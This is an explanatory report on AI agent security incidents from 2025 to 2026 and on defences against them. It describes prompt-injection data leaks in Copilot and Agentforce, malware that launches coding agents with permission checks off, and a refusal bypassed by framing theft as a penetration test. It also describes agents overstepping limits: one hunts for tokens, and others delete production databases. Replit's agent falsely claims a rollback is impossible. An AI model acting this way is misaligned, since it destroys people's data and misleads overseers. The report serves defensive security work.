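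ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, let outsiders give the agent instructions through a public web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns enquiries from such forms into sales records, and when the agent later processed a record, it could follow the instructions in it and send customer data out. Noma Security reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). Salesforce regained control of an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

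In January 2026, a flaw was disclosed in ServiceNow, a platform for IT and office workflows. AppOmni, the security company that found it, explains that an outsider could pose as any user by giving that person's email address. ServiceNow had set up a channel for outside agents that used the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. The flaw did not depend on prompt injection.

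AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly harmless by itself, partly because the replies went to an address that the attacker did not control. It became serious because ServiceNow had given customers an example agent that could create almost any record, including a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but the platform treated the attacker as an administrator, so the attacker could send the confirmation too. The agent could run even if a company had never offered it to staff, as long as it was still marked active.

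ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report in October 2025 and removed the example agent. Nobody had seen the flaw exploited when TechRadar published *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*.

### The same leaks again in 2026

Three more disclosures in 2026 involved Copilot or Agentforce. The first, SearchLeak, required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text in the link as a request, searched the employee's data and sent out what it found. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and login codes among the data at risk. Taler works for Varonis, the security company that found the flaw. According to The Next Web, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in June, and customers again did not need to act.

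SalesBleed, published in September, leaked Agentforce data through the same kind of web form as ForcedLeak and bypassed the safeguard Salesforce had added after ForcedLeak. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the data left through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address for a web name. An attacker can hide data in the name and read it from the lookup, even if no web page loads. Salesforce fixed this in August.

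The most recent is ReLeak, which the finders of EchoLeak published on 3 December 2026. They now work at Cato Networks, which bought Aim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three ways a hostile email could cause data to be sent to an outside server. In the first, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image whose address contained the data. In the second, Copilot wrote the data into a link inside a new document, and Microsoft's background systems then opened the link. The third ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no outside network access. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test the hostile prompts, and attackers can do the same.

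Microsoft patched all three flaws, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign", but the article gives no evidence of real attacks. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. At least one flaw therefore stayed open for 87 days or more after Microsoft learned of it.

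Cato complains that Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, but its complaint has some support. Microsoft and Salesforce each blocked the data leak routes that researchers had shown them, but researchers then found others because the models still could not reliably distinguish outside text from legitimate requests.

### What a disclosure leaves unknown

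A working demonstration proves that an outsider could have reached a company's data, but it doesn't show how often anyone did. The researchers ran their attacks as tests, and the vendor usually fixed the flaw before the public heard of it.

"No known exploitation" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because victims may see little or no sign of an attack. The victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the vendor's servers sent out the stolen data, so the customer's browsers and laptops might have had no record of it. The customer then has to trust the vendor's search of its own logs.

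A growing list of named flaws doesn't prove that attacks are becoming more common. Most of the companies that find these flaws sell protection against them, and Microsoft and Salesforce products attract many researchers. Severity scores don't show how common attacks are either, since they rate how bad an attack could be. The scores also vary by scorer. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

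Attackers target this kind of software. In June 2026, ServiceNow told customers about another flaw that appeared to have been exploited, according to SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches Vulnerability Exploited Against Some Customers*, but no public evidence connects it to agents. The best-documented theft that involved an AI product and had hundreds of potential victims is the Salesloft Drift case.

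### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, makes sales software. To be useful, Drift needs to connect to the systems where a company keeps its contacts, and many customers had connected it to Salesforce through an OAuth grant.

An administrator creates such a grant by clicking "allow" once. The application then receives an access token, which works like a temporary pass, and usually a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. Salesloft held these tokens for all its Drift customers, so a thief who broke into Salesloft could also enter hundreds of other companies' systems.

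The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to a Salesloft statement reported by The Hacker News (2025). They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. When CyberScoop covered the findings, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

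From 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems, according to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The tokens let them query customer accounts, user lists, sales opportunities and support cases. They searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which Google believes was their main purpose. On 9 August they also used tokens from a separate Drift Email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

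Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift on its website. Cloudflare (2025) found that the attackers first entered its Salesforce system on 12 August. The next day they took some customer data from its support cases, then counted records and worked out how large an export the system would allow. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

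On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, including the refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. This cut off access without customers having to act. But Cloudflare did not learn it was a victim until 23 August, when the thieves had already held its customers' keys for at least six days. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after finding that the theft extended beyond Salesforce, and on 28 August it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesforce and Salesloft restored their connection on 7 September, SecurityWeek reports, but the restored connection did not cover everything Drift had been able to reach.

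Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed an impact, a count that leaves out any victims that had not come forward.

The attackers used the chat agent's tokens to send their own queries straight to Salesforce, which accepted them as Drift's. They did not need prompt injection, so even a perfect defence against it would not have stopped them. The same theft could have happened through a calendar tool with the same access. The agent mattered because so many companies had given Salesloft standing access to their customer records in order to use it. An OAuth grant to an AI application also played a part in the 2026 breach of Vercel, a web-hosting company.

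### What only the vendor can fix

Customers could not have fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak, because the faults were in how Microsoft's service combined outside text with company data and in which outside addresses its software would contact. Only Salesloft could protect the tokens stored in Drift's cloud environment, and only ServiceNow could replace a secret it had given to every customer.

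ServiceNow updated the instances it hosted, but customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cyber security institute. Self-hosted customers who missed the notice stayed exposed after the hosted instances had been updated.

Vendors can also deal with the cause more directly. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails separate from internal documents in the prompt and labeling the emails as untrusted. The labels help only if the model follows them. A firmer option is for the service to leave out outside emails when it is working with confidential files. This makes the service less useful, since an employee may want a supplier's email and an internal budget in the same answer.

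Vendors also decide which controls a customer gets. A company can't require an agent to use the permissions of the person asking if the platform offers only stored connections, and it can't examine records the vendor doesn't keep.

### What only the customer can fix

The customer has to decide what each team and agent can access, because a vendor doesn't know that the sales team shouldn't see an HR folder or that the expenses agent shouldn't have access to payroll.

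The company first has to decide who may build agents and who may share them, with a stricter rule for sharing. An agent that only its maker uses gives nobody else new access, as long as it doesn't take instructions from outside material. When the maker shares it, a reviewer should check whose connection it uses, what it can change and whether it reads text from outsiders. The security team should also get an alert when someone turns off an agent's approvals or sets it to run on a schedule, because the ChatGPT attack involved both. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow administrators can require approval before an agent goes live and can list agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. Deactivating unused agents would have helped with the January flaw, in which an attacker could use an active agent that no employee was using.

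OAuth grants need an owner and an end date. Nudge Security finds an average of 88 grants per employee in its dataset, 31 of which allow access to data. At that rate, a company of 500 has about 15,500 grants that can reach its data, far too many to review by hand. The company can require an administrator's approval for new applications that ask for sensitive data, and let unused grants expire.

After the Drift theft, Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, and started replacing those secrets weekly. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen secret works, but the attackers took less than five days from their first login to the final export. Narrower permissions would have been better protection. If a website chat agent only needs to add new contacts, its token can be blocked from reading old support cases, so a thief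 who stole the token couldn't read them either. Cloudflare also recommends accepting connections only from expected network addresses. That might have stopped the final export, which came from a rented server at DigitalOcean, but it might not have stopped an attacker working from inside Drift's own cloud environment.

Repairing file permissions is slow because someone who knows the files has to decide who needs them. Sites open to all staff that contain payroll, contracts or passwords are a sensible place to start. Excluding a site from the assistant's search can help in the meantime, but an attacker with an employee's password can still open the files. Tighter permissions also reduce what future flaws like SearchLeak can expose. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's cyber security response team, recommends reviewing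 Microsoft 365 permissions even though Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak.

Companies also need access to the vendor's logs before an incident. A useful log records the person who asked, the agent, the login it used, the documents it retrieved and any outside address it contacted. Without the person and the login, an investigator can't tell the finance manager from the 500 people using the manager's connection. Google advised Drift's customers to ask Salesforce support for the exact queries that the attackers had run, so a victim may depend on the vendor to learn what happened in its own account. Cloudflare had enough records to reconstruct the theft. The attackers took the first customer data within a day of logging in, but the full export came four days after that. An alert on a login from an unfamiliar address could have exposed them before the full export, while an alert on the export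 would have left Cloudflare three minutes to react.

Administrators need a way to switch off a feature without waiting for a patch. ForcedLeak affected only companies that had Web-to-Lead turned on, so turning it off would have closed that route. Cutting off a connected application takes more steps. Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account in Salesforce, revoked the application's credentials and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions from its systems. Administrators should practice switching off an unimportant agent first, because on some platforms the only documented way to stop one agent stops them all.

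## Agents on company-managed computers, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this case to illustrate the first wave of unapproved AI at work. Employees chose the text and pasted it into a web page, which the company could monitor or block. The chatbot received the text but had no other access to the laptop.

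Coding agents changed this during 2025. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode read a project's files, run commands and install software with the rights of the employee who started them. Desktop agents such as Claude Cowork are now bringing the same abilities to analysts, marketers and managers. Although the company manages these computers, the other systems an agent contacts usually record its actions as the employee's.

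### One coding task

Suppose a developer at the bookkeeping company asks a coding agent to find out why German invoices show the wrong due date. The agent searches the project for the code that handles dates and reads whatever looks relevant. Each file it reads goes to the model provider as part of the next prompt. If the folder contains a settings file with a database password, the agent may read that file and send the password to the provider as well.

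The agent then opens a shell, the program that runs typed commands. It runs the tests, finds that a package is missing and installs it from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Packages can include scripts that run during installation, so a stranger's code now runs on the laptop with the developer's rights.

The original bug report is in the company's issue tracker, which the agent reaches through an MCP server. A local MCP server is another program on the laptop that runs with the developer's permissions. A customer wrote the bug report, so an outsider can put text into the prompt.

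Once the fix works, the agent sends it to GitHub with a token stored on the laptop. The laptop may also hold keys to the company's cloud account, which an agent can search for. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic gives an example adapted from its own incident log. An agent that hit a login error partway through a task searched settings and configuration files for other tokens so that it could finish, though nobody had attacked it.

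On its network, the company sees encrypted connections to the model provider, npm, GitHub and the issue tracker, most of which the developer uses every day. The stored keys largely determine how much harm the task could do. In customer data from Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, 22.2% of local agents had direct access to a database or another data source.

### Two attacks on developers' tools

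In July 2025 an attacker slipped instructions for an agent into the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to the VS Code editor. According to the AWS bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build system held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and the build system included that code in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July.

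The attacker's code, delivered through an official update, was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with its confirmations off and tell it to return the computer "to a near-factory state". The prompt also covered any cloud storage the agent could reach, according to *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* by Wiz, a cloud security company. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reports that the code ran when VS Code launched the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the agent. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems.

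An attack on Nx did succeed the next month, although the attack's AI component contributed little. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects and has 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). According to Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner), attackers used a stolen publishing token on 26 August to release malicious versions for four hours. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) found that the malicious code ran during installation, and only on Linux and macOS.

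Ordinary code in the package collected GitHub and npm tokens and posted them in a new public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. The malware also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to list files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked. About half the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and refusals became a problem for the attacker after the prompt was rewritten to describe the task as an authorised penetration test. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search blocked almost a quarter of its runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the agents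 helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets.

The ordinary code did much more damage. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and the leaked data contained over 2,000 verified secrets. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the first repositories.

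Wiz argues that the Nx attackers would have done better to write and test a search script in advance. That seems right for August 2025, but today's agents are far more capable, so the low success rate may not last. The attackers also didn't need to supply or pay for a model, because the victims' agents were already installed and logged in. Any program running under the developer's account can start such an agent with its permission prompts turned off.

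### Approval prompts, automated checks and sandboxes

Coding agents at first relied on the employee to approve each risky step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither number measures mistakes, since most of the commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they probably read the plans more carefully.

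Users also find ways to avoid the prompts. In Anthropic's data from June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js script, which is close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Built-in exceptions can also be weak. AWS acknowledges in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that some everyday commands could run without confirmation after an agent opened a malicious file.

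Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers measures mistakes more directly. The testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a developer protecting a production system might be more careful. But even that developer would probably struggle to stay alert through hundreds of requests.

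Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project. For shell commands, web requests and most other actions, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the user's messages and the exact action, then allows or blocks it. The classifier's input excludes the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, and tool output, which might contain an attacker's text. A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

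Published miss rates for auto mode vary widely. The highest comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

| Who or what checked the action | Actions in the test | Share missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 prompts showing a clearly dangerous command | 86.4% | Anthropic |
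| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases where an agent went beyond its instructions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Attacks that Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions | 7% | Anthropic |
| Auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | Machine Heart |

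The rates differ mainly because some actions are much harder to judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The sample is also small, so nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The ambiguous tasks are harder still to judge, and some of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which auto mode doesn't check.

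Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

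A sandbox limits what an agent can do without judging individual actions. Claude Code's sandbox confines changes to the project folder and sends all network traffic through a program outside the sandbox, which allows only approved addresses. It needs both limits because an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, and one that can change system files could remove the network limit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing led to 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, but it gives no matching figure for attacks stopped.

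A sandbox's rules still apply if an attacker completely fools the model, but the attacker may be able to send data out through an approved address. The Nx malware sent stolen secrets to GitHub, which most developers' sandboxes have to allow. For its cloud sessions, Anthropic therefore also checks that code goes only to the permitted branch. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, since each new tool may need another exception.

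A company can combine the sandbox and the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends running auto mode in isolated environments because the classifier will sometimes allow a risky action. The sandbox limits the harm from such actions, and the classifier can stop destructive actions inside the project that the sandbox would permit.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

These protections work only on agents that the company knows about. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding tools. Token Security found that 15.9% of local agents used four or more MCP servers, and that the average agent had over ten configuration files scattered across the computer. Both vendors studied companies or developers they had access to, so these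 figures may be higher than at a typical company.

Canale and Soulis built an open-source program, Agent Detector, to look for such agents on Windows laptops. It runs every hour and combines six layers of evidence:

- software identity, such as a program's name or publisher
- runtime structure, meaning which programs start which others
- network connections
- installation records
- configuration files and settings
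- history, meaning traces of past use

They also divide agents and related software into nine classes, which leave different traces.

| Class | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All layers except installation records |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All layers except runtime structure |
| AI code editors | Cursor | All layers except runtime structure |
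| Agents and assistants inside code editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six layers |
| AI browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | LangChain | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A short Python script | Runtime structure, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers | Runtime structure, configuration |

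Home-made agents are the hardest to find. An employee can write one in a few dozen lines of Python, and Windows then records only that Python ran. Such a script keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but Canale and Soulis show why this behaviour isn't enough to identify it.

They describe a running program *p* by its behaviour, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes the programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Identity includes the names of the software and of the service it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if

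β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

A detector that uses only behaviour must give the same answer for two programs whose behaviour looks the same to it. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm. For example, a script that contacts Anthropic's service and runs commands looks the same to such a detector as one that contacts Python's package library and runs the same commands.

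This argument holds only if an agent and an ordinary script behave identically. Real agents may differ from scripts in the timing of their network traffic, which a more sophisticated detector could use. Canale and Soulis tested two simple rules. One flagged Python, Node.js and similar programs that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other flagged any program that had done both.

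Their test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that were not agents by themselves (such as an MCP server running alone) and 9 harmless workloads, including three twins. It ran five times with ordinary user rights and five with administrator rights. Both rules flagged all three twins and a routine npm installation. They caught 9 and 10 of the 12 agents, missing one that used a local model and one that controlled a browser. On the author's laptop, the broader rule also flagged VS Code and the Windows desktop program.

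Agent Detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of the harmless workloads. With ordinary rights, it caught each of the 12 agents in most runs, though it caught two of them in only three of five runs. With administrator rights, it caught 11.

The test ran on one laptop with a home edition of Windows. Nearly all the synthetic agents kept their connections and shells visible constantly, and the scans began seconds after the agents started. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after seeing it fail on five of the test cases, so those cases no longer test it fairly. Even a perfect score of 12 out of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100%, which overlaps the intervals for the simple rules. The test is good evidence of which agents each method can't detect, but it doesn't show how many agents a company would find.

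Timing is a bigger problem in everyday use. Many AI services are reached through servers that also host unrelated websites, so a connection's numerical address doesn't identify the service. Agent Detector has to match the address to a name that Windows looked up recently, and Windows deletes these names after one to five minutes. An agent that keeps its connection open doesn't look the name up again, so the match can fail.

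Canale and Soulis conclude that an hourly scan will usually miss such an agent. If the agent looks up the name once an hour and the scan comes at a random moment, the chance that the name is still there is between 1/60 and 5/60, or about 2% to 8%, by a rough calculation that is not from their study. If both run on fixed hourly timers, the gap between them never changes, so the scan would find the name every time or never. A match counts only as weak evidence unless the agent also has a shell running at that moment. Services with their own address ranges, such as Anthropic's, avoid this problem as long as the connection is open.

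Configuration files may still reveal the agent. They can list MCP servers or contain an unfamiliar address for reaching a model, and they stay on the disk when the agent isn't running. They show that someone set up an agent, though not that anyone still uses it. The tested version read only files in the user's profile and missed those inside individual projects. A home-made script may have no configuration files.

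Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual Linux system, and one that contacted its model through an unlisted address written into its code. A continuous record of programs and connections could catch the five-second agent, but the company would have to store and search far more data.

Canale and Soulis also argue that finding agents matters more as agents start to create other tools. In their model, *X*ₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and *A*ₜ is the number of employees using unapproved agents:

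*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

Each of these employees creates ρ tools a month, and the company retires a share δ of its tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each agent creates σ more tools a month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ. If a company retires 5% of its tools each month and one in ten is an agent, exponential growth would require each agent to create more than one tool every two months. Nobody has measured σ, so the model is not evidence that any company has reached this point.

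When the program finds an unapproved agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis worry that blocking would push employees towards devices the company can't see. But the notice returns at every scan while the agent remains, and people who approve 97% of permission prompts may learn to click through the notice too.

### Browser agents and personal accounts

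A browser agent that uses the employee's normal browser can act on any site where the employee is logged in. For example, a hostile message in webmail could steer the agent to the payroll site open in another tab. A sandbox around the project folder doesn't prevent this, because the harm happens on the website.

Anthropic told NIST that the open web is an unusually hostile environment for an agent. It first released its Claude in Chrome browser agent to about a thousand subscribers and was still calling it a research preview in March 2026. The Trajectory Labs injection test included browser tasks. Across the whole test, no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated review. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both companies' models, so the test excluded the protections in their browser extensions.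 Without any checks, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average, so the result gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

Agent Detector excludes browser connections by design, leaving them to the company's web controls. Those controls can show which sites a browser visited but may not distinguish the employee's clicks from the agent's. A company can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites it needs, and by requiring a person to confirm payments and account changes.

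Approved tools are also hard to spot when employees use them through personal accounts. Agent Detector's approved list contains tools and addresses, so Claude Code on a personal subscription can look the same as Claude Code on the company's subscription. The two may work under different rules. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro and Max plans, which individuals buy, but at first left it optional for Enterprise customers. On a personal account, the employee also chooses whether to opt in to training and analysis for the company's code. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions used accounts that had opted in.

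### Controls for managed computers

Because the company manages the computer, it can set rules that employees and their agents can't change. For Claude Code, administrators can set the default permission mode, turn off auto mode and add actions that auto mode must always refuse. They should also decide whether anyone may switch off permission checks, since the malware in the Nx packages used that option. Project settings need particular care because they may come with someone else's code. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q plugins that let a malicious project run commands from its configuration files once the user had agreed to trust it.

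The company can also delay updates. A one-week wait for new extensions and packages would have kept out both the tampered Amazon Q release, which went undetected for six days, and the Nx versions, which were available for four hours. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

Companies need a list of approved MCP servers. In Token Security's data, 35.1% of MCP servers came from unofficial or unknown sources. A reviewer can inspect a particular version of a local server and pin it, but can't do this with a remote server. Where possible, companies should approve individual tools rather than whole servers, so that an agent can, for example, read bug reports but not delete them.

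Sandboxing should cover package installation as well as the agent's own commands. Claude Code's sandbox restricts both the commands run inside it and any programs they start, including installation scripts. It does not protect a developer who runs the same command in an ordinary terminal.

Keys are safest where the agent can't read them. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's point that a credential can't be stolen from a sandbox it never enters. On a laptop, a separate program can hold the GitHub token, as Anthropic's proxy does for cloud sessions. Keys the agent can still read should have narrow permissions and expire quickly. If the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack had lasted an hour, almost none would have worked the next day.

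Employees need a company account good enough that they do not want to use a personal one. The company can then enforce its use with the sign-in and network restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, and inspect laptops to see which account each tool uses.

Records on the computer have to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, because the systems the agent contacts often can't. A useful record shows which program started each command, under which account, and where the command connected. Microsoft's free logging tool Sysmon can record new processes, network connections and domain name lookups. In the Nx attack, such a record could have shown a package installer starting Claude with its permission checks off. A developer would have little reason to do this, and a company could set an alert to catch it.

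## Agents in servers, cloud systems and software pipelines, 2025 to 2026

A developer usually starts a coding agent on a laptop and may notice when it goes wrong. Backend agents run on a schedule or in response to an event. At the bookkeeping company, one agent might run whenever a customer files a support ticket, and another might check the day's payments at 2 a.m. Nobody watches them work, so the first sign of a mistake may be a customer's complaint the next morning.

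Because no employee is logged in, the agent needs a machine credential, such as a cloud role or an API token. Engineers may have created it for the agent or for an older program. It can last for months and may give access to production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Engineers test changes in separate copies, called development or staging environments, but one credential can give access to both these copies and production.

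Three well-known failures depended on permissions of this kind. A person was using the agent each time, so none is a pure case of an unattended backend agent. But the damage happened in production systems, and a backend agent could easily hold the same permissions.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and by SaaStr's count the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that destroyed live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

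The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a later post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback did work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund (SFist, 2025). Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

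The agent wrongly changed a database during a freeze. It could change production data because development and production shared one database, which SaaStr says it had never suspected. The freeze was only an instruction, so it depended on the agent obeying it. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which news reports emphasized, is weak evidence of the cause because the same agent was wrong about the rollback.

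In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Replit case offline to test whether the shared database was a cause. In their version, an agent fixes a bug and runs the project's tests, which wipe 1,206 records because they use the production database. The models they tried wiped the records in about half the sessions, but in none of the 15 where the tests used a temporary database. SaaStr describes destructive commands rather than a routine test run, so the rebuild doesn't establish what happened at Replit, but it does show that an ordinary step can delete production records when the database is shared.

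### Kiro and PocketOS

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's story, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption affected a system customers used and lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees also described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer.

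Amazon replied that the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The company blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and called the claim of a second event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

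Both accounts of the December interruption could be true. Amazon explains why Kiro was able to make the change, while the Financial Times reports that Kiro chose to delete a live environment, which Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same interruption. But if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro also made a poor choice, one that a human engineer would probably have hesitated to make. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, which gives a second person a chance to stop such a decision before it takes effect.

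PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and its hosting provider, Railway, largely agree on what happened to the PocketOS production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it on 24 April 2026. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, so it searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file.

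PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The next morning, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

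*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's account. A volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but one deleted through its API was erased immediately. Railway also kept offsite copies for disasters, although the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer. It has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane complains that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation steps didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

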